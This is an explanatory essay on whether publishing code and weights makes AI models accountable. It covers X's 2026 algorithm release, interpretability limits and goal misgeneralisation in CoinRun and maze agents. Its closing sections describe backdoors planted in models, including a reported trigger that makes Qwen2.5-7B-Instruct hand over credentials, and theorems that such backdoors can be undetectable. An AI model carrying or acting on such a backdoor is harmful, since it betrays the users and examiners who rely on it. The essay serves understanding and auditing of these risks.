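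In January 2026 Musk promised to publish "all code" that X, formerly Twitter, uses to recommend posts, and to update it every four weeks. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that the first version appeared on 20 January and used a transformer adapted from Grok-1, a language model from Musk's company xAI. In its May release notes, X (2026) said it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", leaving the transformer to learn what to show users from their past behaviour. This makes the code tidier but leaves fewer rules for an outsider to find. The release included a trained two-layer "mini" version of the ranking model so that people could run the whole process. The actions the ranking model predicts now include pausing over a post.

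In July, Musk promised to release X's entire codebase and said that outside reviewers would check that it matched the running system. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, pointed to similar earlier promises and noted that the 2023 code was partial and never updated. "Never updated" is slightly too strong, because Narayanan had seen one early change to the file of coefficients.

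X's release of 13 August was 10 to 15 times larger than its previous one and included the filters and the working coefficients. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it. Suppose the model gives a post a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a copied link. If a like has a coefficient of 1, the possible like adds 0.1 to the post's score and the possible copied link adds 0.4. A reader can check this sum and argue that copied links count for too much. The reasons the model put the chance of a copied link at 1% are somewhere in its weights.

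Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X still withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules. As in 2023, the company said spammers would use them to avoid detection. According to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), outside researchers had trained and run the scoring system before the release. This is good evidence that the code works but weaker evidence about the feed on X, because a model that outsiders train will generally have different weights. Narayanan argued in 2023 that data matters much more than code, and that two models trained on different data with the same algorithm will usually behave less alike than two trained on the same data with different algorithms.

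Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said he wanted the public to be able to answer questions such as "Why am I seeing this post?" and "Am I shadowbanned?" for themselves. People can answer only part of the first question from the published formula. For the second, X launched a tool that gives selected users the labels on their own accounts and posts. Those users can learn more about whether X has restricted them from the labels than from the code.

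### An earlier argument about accountability

Musk's promise of outside reviewers responded to a problem that legal scholars and computer scientists had raised years before. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues argued that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient to hold an automated decision-maker to account.

Publishing source code isn't enough to make an AI model transparent. Even experts often can't predict from the code how a program will behave, and if the program uses machine learning, much of its decision rule comes from data. Publishing code also doesn't prove that an organisation used it in a given case. For instance, the code for a lottery may draw names fairly, but nobody can tell from reading it whether an official reran the draw until a friend won.

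Disclosure isn't necessary to show that an agency followed its own rule, because cryptography can prove it. Before making any decisions, the agency can publish a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope containing the rule. Later it can give a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that it applied the sealed rule to a particular person, without revealing the rule. This would deter an agency from secretly changing the rule for someone it disliked. It wouldn't show that the rule was fair, though designers might be able to build in ways to prove some further properties.

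The argument also applies to neural networks. A company could prove that it used the same weights for every customer without publishing them or knowing how they produce their results.

### Many eyes and compiled programs

Programmers who favour open source often quote Eric Raymond's remark that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Casado's description of readers who "pore over each line" is a version of the same idea, and the open letter of July 2026 also drew on the record of open-source software. The remark is only partly true of ordinary software. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, was in public code for two years before anyone reported it in 2014. But the people who found it could point to a missing check on the length of a message, and the repair took a few lines.

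Much of this carries over to open weights, without anyone having to read them. Thousands of people can test identical copies of a model and report what goes wrong. They can make and share their own versions, known as forks. They can also fix faults by training the model further or by changing its activations, as Transluce did to correct a model's comparison of 9.9 and 9.11.

Reviewing a fix to a model is much harder than reviewing a fix to ordinary software. A programmer can see which lines of code someone has changed and work out the effects. Further training may change most of a model's weights slightly, and a reviewer can learn almost nothing from a list of those changes, so the new version has to be tested again. A programmer can show that the length check removes the flaw in OpenSSL for every message, but someone who has trained a model to stop giving a bad answer knows only that it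 stopped in the cases they tried.

*AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (Schneier, 2024) is a blog post criticising a new definition of open-source AI. One reader commented that a network's weights are also like a compiled program's machine code, so publishing them is like publishing a free program without its source. The comparison fits what users get. They can run and copy the model, and specialists can alter it or work out some of what it does, much as Nanda and colleagues did with their adding network.

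A compiled program normally starts as source code that people wrote, and the developer can check that code to see what a part is for. OpenAI's engineers can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, because nobody ever wrote a readable version of it.

Schneier says the training data is the source code, since that is how the model "gets programmed". Whether or not a legal definition should treat it that way, reading the data is a poor substitute for reading source code. A person who read all of the roughly 3,800 sums that Nanda and colleagues used would learn that the task was addition, but not that the trained network used cosines to do it. Zhong and colleagues trained their networks on the same kind of sums, and some learned an algorithm called the Clock while others learned one called the Pizza.

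## Why the weights do not state what the model computes

The weights of a Clock or a Pizza network determine every answer it gives, so they must contain its method. But researchers had to work hard to find it, and simply reading the numbers explains little, for several reasons.

### Many weight files for one model

A single weight means nothing without the weights around it. Take a network with two inputs, one output and two hidden units in between. A hidden unit, or neuron, is one of the intermediate numbers that a layer computes. As before, *f* replaces negative numbers with zero. The network computes

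*y* = 2 · *f*(0.5*x*₁ − 0.3*x*₂) − 1 · *f*(0.4*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂)

For the inputs 2 and 1, the hidden units equal 0.7 and 0.9, and the output is 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5. If the two units swap places, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, the network adds the same two terms in the opposite order. Every output stays the same, but the first weight in the file changes from 0.5 to 0.4. A layer with *h* hidden units has *h*! possible orders (*h* × (*h* − 1) × … × 1). Unless some units are identical, each order gives a different weight file for the same function. For the 512 neurons in the middle of Nanda's adding network, the number of such files has 1,167 digits.

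The size of a weight is just as arbitrary. Multiplying the weights into the first unit by 10 makes them 5 and −3, and dividing the weight out of it by 10 makes that 0.2. For the inputs 2 and 1, the unit now computes 7 instead of 0.7, but it still contributes 1.4 to the output. This works for any positive factor *c* because *f*(*cz*) = *cf*(*z*). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a more general version for the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. Applying a random linear transformation to those lists and its inverse to the weights that come next produces a model with identical outputs, in which each position in the list means something different.

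These symmetries alone are not a serious obstacle. A programmer can rename every variable in a program and reorder its functions, and a patient reader can still follow it. But names in a program usually describe something, whereas a weight has only a position and a value. A researcher who has worked out what the 40th neuron does in one network also can't assume that the 40th neuron in another does the same thing, even if both networks use the same method.

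### The same weight on different inputs

A weight's effect on the output depends on the input. For the inputs 1 and 4, the first hidden unit in the small network gets a sum of −0.7, which *f* turns into 0. Raising the weight 0.5 to 0.6 changes the sum to −0.6, which *f* also turns into 0, so the output doesn't change. For the inputs 2 and 1, the same change in the weight raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9.

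When both units are on, the network reduces to *y* = 0.6*x*₁ − 0.7*x*₂. When only the second is on, it reduces to *y* = −0.4*x*₁ − 0.1*x*₂. These formulas are as easy to read as the lender's rule about income, but the number of formulas grows very quickly as units are added. Ten units can have up to 1,024 on-off combinations, and a hundred can have about 10³⁰. The weight file doesn't list the formulas, and a reader would also have to know which inputs each one applies to.

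In large models, how the weights are used also depends on the text, through attention and mixture-of-experts layers. Researchers therefore spend much of their time studying activations, which show what the model computed for a particular input.

### Five features in two neurons

Activations would be easy to interpret if each neuron responded to one recognisable thing. Elhage and colleagues describe an ideal image classifier in which one neuron would respond only to the colour red and another only to a dog's snout. Some neurons in real networks behave like this, but many respond to several unrelated things. Neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

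Their explanation is superposition. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the model represents internally, often as a direction in the space of its activations. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons and they interfere with one another. Elhage and colleagues showed that this happens in small networks that they trained on artificial data. One such network had to squeeze five features into two numbers and then recover them:

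*h* = *Wx*

*y* = *f*(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of five features, *W* is a grid of weights with two rows and five columns, and *W*ᵀ is the same grid with its rows and columns swapped. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

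The corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. The pentagon can face any way, and in this example the first feature is at 10 degrees:

| Feature | Direction | Weight to neuron 1 | Weight to neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10° | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 82° | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 154° | −0.90 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 226° | −0.69 | −0.72 |
| 5 | 298° | 0.47 | −0.88 |

All ten weights differ from zero, so each neuron responds to all five features. If neuron 1 has a value of 0.5, for instance, feature 1 could be active at about half strength, feature 5 could be active at slightly more than full strength, or several features could be active together. (Elhage and colleagues usually keep the word "neuron" for places where a function like *f* acts, so they would call these two numbers dimensions.)

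To recover a feature, the network measures how far the two neurons' values point in that feature's direction. Two features 72 degrees apart overlap by cos 72° = 0.31, and two features 144 degrees apart overlap by cos 144° = −0.81. With a bias *b* of −0.31, the readout is as follows:

| Active at strength 1 | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 | Readout 4 | Readout 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
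| Features 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, its readout is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. Its neighbours, features 2 and 5, get 0.31 − 0.31 = 0, and the other two get a negative number, which *f* turns into 0. The network correctly identifies the active feature but understates its strength. When features 1 and 3 are both active, each gets 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which becomes 0, while feature 2, which lies between them, gets 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31. The network therefore outputs a positive value only for feature 2, which is absent, and misses the two features that are present.

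Features 1 and 3 together set the two neurons to 0.09 and 0.61, and feature 2 alone at 62% strength gives the same two values. Someone who recorded these activations could not tell which had happened, even with a better readout.

The arrangement is still worthwhile for the network. If each feature is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, the active features will be exactly two non-neighbours on only about 3.6% of inputs. Storing only two features, at right angles, would avoid the confusion, but the network could not represent the other three. Larger networks can gain much more, because a space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

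The columns of the pentagon table have clear meanings only because the researchers chose the five features themselves. For a real language model, nobody has a list of the features or knows how many there are. Researchers now try to separate them with sparse autoencoders, another kind of network trained on the model's activations. They have not settled what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and provisionally adopted one, roughly that a feature is anything that would reliably get its own neuron in a large enough network. They also cautioned that it was very unclear how far their results applied to real networks. Superposition is therefore well demonstrated in small models and a likely but unproven explanation for what people see in large ones.

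### A network that plays Sokoban

The difficulties so far would matter less if enough effort could overcome them, and studies of small networks to which researchers had complete access help test this. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines one such network, which plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Several of the researchers had trained the network for an earlier paper, over 2 billion steps of play on 900,000 levels. Its final block alone has about 0.8 million parameters.

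The network keeps its memory in 96 channels, each of which is a grid of numbers laid over the board. The researchers inspected every channel by hand:

| What the channel represents | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future path of a box | 20 |
| Future path of the player | 10 |
| Paths in several directions combined | 29 |
| The next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| No pattern that the researchers could find | 21 |

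A high number on a square in a "box right" channel means that the network plans to push a box right from that square. The weights build these plans in stages. Some weights mark the squares next to the boxes and targets, and others extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative numbers, which travel back along the path and erase it so another route can replace it. If two routes remain, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

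The network also gives a practical example of weights whose effect depends on the input. Sometimes one box has to go right from a square and a second box has to go down from the same square later. The network stores the later move in a long-term channel, and the weights that copy it to a short-term channel have no effect until the first box has moved.

The evidence for this account comes from experiments that changed the network. When the researchers erased the memory of the 59 path channels, the number of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To check that the larger drop wasn't simply due to erasing more channels, they erased 37 path channels chosen at random, and the number still fell by 41.3%. By editing the channels for the next move, they could make the player take a different move about 99% of the time. Editing the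 player's path channels worked only 53.2% of the time, partly because those channels have no effect while the player is pushing a box.

They also used their explanation to repair the network. It had trained on 10 by 10 boards, and on much larger ones its plans faded before reaching the target. When they multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the plans by 1.2, the network solved a 40 by 40 level that it had previously failed. Four other networks trained from different random starting points had similar channels and similar weights for extending paths, so the method was not unique to one training run.

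Still, they describe the network as only partly reverse-engineered. They can't explain how it decides to leave one box and work on another. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, sometimes makes the network choose a different plan for no apparent reason. Twenty-one of the 96 channels have no label, although these channels seem to matter little to its play.

Taufeeque and colleagues believe that no one has described a network of this complexity in more detail. They say that explanations of large language models, including one of Anthropic's Claude models, typically cover a simpler process and sometimes apply only to the prompt under study. Their account comes from the weights and applies to any Sokoban level. But producing it took a specialist team that had the data, the training code and the checkpoints, and the network can only play Sokoban.

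### Proofs about a very small network

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a much smaller network and set a stricter standard in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their transformer takes four numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. Its dimensions imply 8,320 parameters, about one for every 14 million in gpt-oss-120b, and a person could read them all aloud in under two and a half hours.

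The network learned a simple method. It gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. Given 3, 17, 40 and 41, for example, it puts about 77% of its attention on 41 and nearly all the rest on 40. The copying is reliable except for the lowest numbers, which are the largest of the four in only about one sequence in 7,000. The 151 networks the researchers trained gave the right answer 99.92% of the time on average.

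They then asked how much of that accuracy they could prove. Running the network on all 16.8 million possible sequences proves the exact figure but requires no understanding of how the network works. An explanation of how it works should allow a shorter proof that skips most of the cases, though the proof has to assume the worst case wherever the explanation has gaps.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations (estimated) | Guaranteed accuracy |
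|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat attention and copying as separate parts, and check only sequences with up to three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The last figure is a guaranteed minimum, and the network's real accuracy is still 99.9%. The explanation may well be correct, but it doesn't account for everything in the weights. The attention weights, for instance, closely follow the simple rule of favouring larger numbers, but with small irregularities that have no pattern anyone can describe. These irregularities have little combined effect when the network runs. Without an explanation for this, a proof has to assume that they all push towards the wrong answer, and in some of the shortest proofs this made the guarantee worthless. The researchers also found no shortcut for the copying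 part, and had to multiply out its weights in full.

Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why small errors don't accumulate. If so, some proofs about a large model could be impractical even with a good explanation of how it works. They suggest that researchers might accept arguments about typical behavior instead of worst-case guarantees. An auditor could often use such arguments, but would learn little from them about what happens when someone deliberately searches for an input that makes the model fail.

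### When several explanations fit

Both studies assume there is one correct explanation. Researchers can't identify it from outputs alone, because networks that use different methods can give the same answers, as the Clock and Pizza networks did.

Researchers therefore test explanations by changing activations inside the network, as Taufeeque's team did, but more than one explanation may pass. Méloux and colleagues (2025) went through all the candidate explanations for some toy networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that several different explanations could meet the field's current criteria at once. These included different circuits, meaning sets of parts and connections that reproduce a behaviour on their own, and different interpretations of what the parts do.

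The result is limited to networks small enough to search exhaustively, and stricter criteria might have ruled out some of the explanations. It matters a great deal for finding out which reasoning a model "really" used, but less for predicting or controlling the model, since two explanations that make the same predictions are equally useful for that.

Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in language models. They gave a simple copying task to five open models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. After a text such as "A B C D … A B C", the model should continue with D. They searched for circuits with a program called ACDC, which goes through a model's connections one at a time. It replaces each connection's value with the one from an altered input, and discards the connection if the output barely changes. They ran the search three times for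 each model on each of five sets of words, four of which ranged from rare to common, which produced 75 circuits.

A model seems to copy rare and common words in the same way. The circuits for them looked different, but a circuit that the researchers found with one set of words also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99% of a full circuit's performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of words also returned different circuits, so the search program seems to return one of many interchangeable versions each time.

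This is more encouraging than the toy network results, because the circuit diagrams differed but the computation was the same. Still, two teams auditing a model with the same weights and the same method could produce different diagrams without either having made a mistake. The study covered one copying task, with a smaller check on grammar, and it examined connections between large parts of the models, so it could not rule out differences inside those parts.

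### How hard the search can be

A search for circuits can also take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied this mathematically in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. One of their problems is to take a network, an input and a number *u*, and find a set of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on that input, or establish that there isn't one.

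Trying every set is feasible only for the smallest networks. A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ sets, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need around 40 trillion years. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the problem are NP-hard. A fast method for solving every case of an NP-hard problem would also quickly solve many other difficult problems in areas such as scheduling and logic, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

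Finding the smallest circuit can remain hard even for networks with few layers. Many versions of the problem also remain hard if a circuit close to the smallest size is acceptable, or if the method is allowed to fail occasionally.

These results apply to multi-layer perceptrons, a basic kind of network that is also a component of the transformers behind language models, and they treat each neuron as a separate part. Most importantly, they describe the worst case. No known method can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, but the instances people care about may be much easier. For example, delivery companies plan good routes every day, although finding the shortest one is NP-hard.

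Adolfi and colleagues reply that too little is known about interpretability problems to say which ones are easy. They also point out that existing search methods often give conflicting results or return circuits that don't behave like the full model. These failures are a fair reason for caution, but they could also have other causes, such as poorly designed methods.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary cases are manageable. *MechRL* (2026) compares three search methods and reports that ACDC found the smallest circuit that met a set standard for nine of ten behaviours, although it needed a lot of computing time. This shows only that ACDC did better than the other two methods, since nobody knows whether a smaller circuit exists.

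Researchers can also settle for a partial explanation. Adolfi and colleagues give an efficient way to find circuits that reproduce a behaviour and contain at least one neuron known to be essential, along with others that may be superfluous. Such a circuit isn't the shortest explanation, but someone who wants to switch the behaviour off only needs to find a part it depends on. Partial knowledge was enough to correct Llama's answer about 9.9 and 9.11, and to get the Sokoban network through a larger level while 21 of its channels were still unexplained.

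*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) offers a more ambitious defence. It argues that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand, and that an explanation can fit a model well or badly in a well-defined sense. But it also says that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if a further principle, "explanatory optimism", is true, and it presents that principle as a conjecture.

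### What the field says is missing

In January 2025, 29 researchers from companies, universities and non-profit groups published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of what they had yet to work out. They wrote that the field "still has considerable distance to cover" before it makes satisfactory progress on most of its goals. They included Neel Nanda and researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire, who all have an interest in the field's success.

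The review defines understanding as being able to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms either to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. The second standard is much easier to meet, and the repairs to Llama and the Sokoban network meet it. Even the Sokoban network isn't understood well enough to meet the first, since its choice of plan sometimes changes in ways that the people who know it best can't explain.

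Guessing how a model works from its behaviour is unreliable, because networks often solve problems differently from people. Some image models described in the review recognise elephants more by the texture of their skin than by their shape, and others recognise fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Researchers therefore have to take a network apart, describe what the parts do and test those descriptions. According to the review, there are gaps at each stage.

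A network is hard to take apart because it doesn't divide naturally into the components that engineers gave it. Single neurons and attention heads respond to unrelated things. The review adds that current methods for finding better divisions lack solid theoretical foundations. Theorists are still working on those foundations. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) returns to the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, makes all the features equally important, and studies when a network stores all of them and when it stores only some. This may help explain why superposition takes the form it does, although the model is much simpler than a real network.

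The review also calls for more automation, because so much of the work depends on people inspecting networks by hand. *MechRL* trained a program to choose circuits, and the program could handle behaviours absent from its training. But its circuits were often several times larger than the ones ACDC found, and training it took about 600,000 runs of the models. The program also automates only the search, so someone still has to work out what the parts of a circuit do.

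Testing the descriptions is also difficult. A common technique is to train a probe, a simple program that predicts some property of the input or of the model's behaviour from the activations. According to the review, a probe may pick up activations that correlate with the property but have no effect on what the model does. This happened with the Sokoban network. Earlier researchers had found its plans with probes, but editing the player's path through a probe changed the next move only 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% for editing the channels that Taufeeque and colleagues identified.

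Tests can also overstate a circuit's accuracy. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every connection that leads out of its parts, including those the search discarded. When Makou and colleagues kept only the connections the search had selected, accuracy was up to 85 percentage points lower.

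## Why the weights do not reveal goals or hidden behaviour

People who use or regulate AI models usually want to know what a model will do in untested situations and whether someone has planted behaviour in it that ordinary tests don't reveal, rather than details such as which circuit copies a word. The weights determine both answers, but an examiner can't find either by reading the file.

### What a learned goal is

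A learned goal is whatever a system's behaviour tends towards across situations, including situations that were not in its training. A chess program has the goal of winning in this sense, because it plays towards a win even from new positions. The definition concerns only behaviour, so a system can have a learned goal without wanting anything.

Researchers disagree about whether language models have goals in a stronger sense, such as an internal representation of some outcome that steers their choices across conversations. Some expect training to produce such goals. Others think a language model mostly imitates whichever writer or character fits the text, so any apparent goal changes with the prompt.

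Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the behavioural definition into mathematics. They worked with reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in an environment and training strengthens whatever earned it a reward. They take the path *τ* that the program follows and compare two explanations of it. Either the program is an "agent" pursuing some reward *R*, or it is a "device" *d* that reacts to what is in front of it by a fixed rule:

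*p*(*τ*, agent) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *R*) · *η*(*R*), summed over the possible rewards

*p*(*τ*, device) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *d*) · *η*(*d*), summed over the possible devices

Here *η* is how plausible each reward or device seems before anyone has seen the path. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the program earns little of the intended reward in a new setting, but the agent explanation is still more probable than the device explanation. The program is then competently pursuing something other than what its trainers rewarded.

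Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a small grid. One set of paths always led to where the target had been during training, although the target had moved. These paths were about 8 million times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. The device explanation fitted better for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The researchers concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments. Nobody has a list of all the rewards a language model might be pursuing.

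### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles. The only way to score is to reach a coin, which earns 10 points. Langosco and colleagues trained a program on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In these levels, a program that aimed to go right would therefore earn the same reward as one that aimed to reach the coin.

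They then moved the coin to random places. The program still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, and it generally ignored the coin.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports that a program trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. The program ran past the coin when it was out of the way, but a player who runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so the score could be mistaken for moderate success at pursuing coins. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the paper suggests that the trained program's small advantage may come simply from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

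The program might have been heading for the wall at the end rather than just going right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The program reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "go right" was the better description of its goal. The network also contained a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps train the part that chooses the moves. The critic's estimate was highest just before the program passed through the wall, and it did not discernibly change when a coin was present. The critic had learned to value the wall and the part that chooses the moves had learned to go right, but neither had learned to pursue the coin.

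A second experiment tested whether the program had learned to seek a colour or a shape. In training, it had to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and the program went to the gem 89% of the time. Seeking yellow and seeking a diagonal line had earned the same reward in training, so the preference for colour came from the network and the training method.

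More varied training helps. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the program was much more likely to pursue it. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the program to find them anywhere. More variety was needed in a maze game where a mouse had to find cheese that was always somewhere in the top right corner. The program kept using the location as a guide until that region was quite large.

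Publishing the CoinRun code would have misled a reader about what the program had learned, because the code rewards only getting the coin. A careful reader of the training levels might have noticed that the coin never moved, and realised that the program could have learned either goal. They would have had to move the coin and watch the program to find out which one it had learned.

### Signals inside a maze network

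Researchers with full access can also look for a goal inside the network. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using one of the maze networks that Langosco's team had trained. The network had 3.5 million parameters and steered a mouse through mazes containing cheese. In training, the cheese was always within the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. In new mazes, where the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

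The researchers first studied the mouse's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would have been right that often. A formula using three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for the length of the walk.

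About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of the channels had high values at the position of the cheese. They replaced the values in those channels with values from a different maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected the mouse's route mainly by encoding where the cheese was.

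In one test, the researchers changed only one activation out of 32,768, setting it to 5.5 in one of the channels. The mouse then often walked to the matching spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This is strong evidence that the network uses the signal.

The eleven channels do not fully explain where the mouse goes. The researchers measured how readily they could send the mouse to a square by averaging the probabilities of the steps along the path to it. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were especially hard to target.

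The experiments also leave some doubt about whether the signal is a goal. The edited activation may have changed where the network located the cheese without changing its tendency to go there. Another of the researchers' results fits this reading. They recorded how the activations differed with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted the difference while the mouse was moving. The mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese, and often behaved as if the network could not detect it. Adding the difference, which might have been expected to make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese, had no effect on its choices.

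Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations and conclude that the network has several goals, which depend on the context. Their evidence supports this as a description of the network's behaviour. They found where the network represents the position of one target, but not the full mechanism that makes it head for the cheese in one maze and the corner in another.

They also knew what to look for, because the cheese is visible on the screen and the mouse's behaviour had already suggested both targets. Someone examining a language model may have no list of candidate goals, which is one reason researchers practise on models that colleagues have trained to have hidden objectives.

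### What a backdoor is

The program in CoinRun learned the wrong goal by accident, and moving the coin was enough to expose it. A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately plants in a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them all.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a contractor to train a model for approving loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on past applications. But the contractor can secretly sell applicants a tiny change to their details, such as the last digits of the amount they ask for, that makes the model approve the loan.

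The open language models that companies use can also contain backdoors. In 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery demonstrated one that made Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hand over a project's credentials when the trigger appeared, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

### Two theorems about undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions in cryptography, that in some cases the bank could not find the backdoor even by examining the model closely.

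Their definition of "undetectable" compares two models. One, *h*, comes from honest training, and the other, *h*′, comes from a dishonest trainer who keeps a secret key for using the backdoor. An examiner runs some test *A* that outputs 1 for "backdoored". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

|Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h*′) = 1]| ≤ *n*^(−*ω*(1))

The number *n* sets the level of security, much as the length of a key does in encryption. As *n* grows, the right-hand side shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of *n*, such as 1/*n* or 1/*n*². A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, which includes practically every method that people could use on a large model. Under this definition, an efficient test that flags 90% of the backdoored models will also flag about 90% of the models without backdoors.

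Goldwasser and colleagues proved one theorem for examiners with black-box access and another for examiners with white-box access:

| | Black-box theorem | White-box theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Classifiers and similar predictors from any training procedure | Networks with one hidden layer that come from the Random Fourier Features method |
| What the examiner has | Answers to any inputs they choose | All the weights, and the training data |
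| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | At least one of two problems about lattices is hard for quantum computers |
| Conclusion | An undetectable backdoor exists | An undetectable backdoor exists |
| Can someone without the key learn to use it from examples? | No | Yes, one example is enough |

The black-box theorem assumes that secure digital signatures are possible, which is very widely accepted. These signatures protect websites and software updates, and they are possible as long as some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

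The white-box theorem covers a much narrower class of models. They have the form

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ *wᵢ* · cos(2π(*gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*)) )

where *x* is a list of *d* numbers and the answer is +1 or −1, for example to approve or refuse a loan. The numbers *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* are random and stay as they are, and training sets only the *wᵢ*. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in a great many dimensions. One of the two problems is to estimate the length of the shortest step between points of the grid, and the other is to find a full set of short steps in independent directions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of such problems for encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

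The theorem also requires that the sum inside the brackets is never extremely close to zero. The secret change to an input then reverses the model's answer by altering at most *d*^(1/*c*) of the input's *d* numbers, where the constant *c* can be any whole number. For an input of 10,000 numbers and *c* = 2, that is at most 100 numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues outline a similar white-box result for another kind of network with one hidden layer, whose function *f* replaces negative numbers with zero. That result assumes that sparse PCA, the statistical problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data, is hard to solve.

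### How far the theorems reach

If its assumptions hold, the white-box theorem shows that having a model's weights and training data is not always enough to rule out a backdoor. The theorem establishes this for one class of backdoors, but does not show that every backdoor is undetectable. The backdoors that real attackers use may be much easier to find.

Language models also have many layers, and training adjusts the weights in all of them, whereas the white-box theorem is about models whose first layer stays random. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive the kind of training most neural networks go through.

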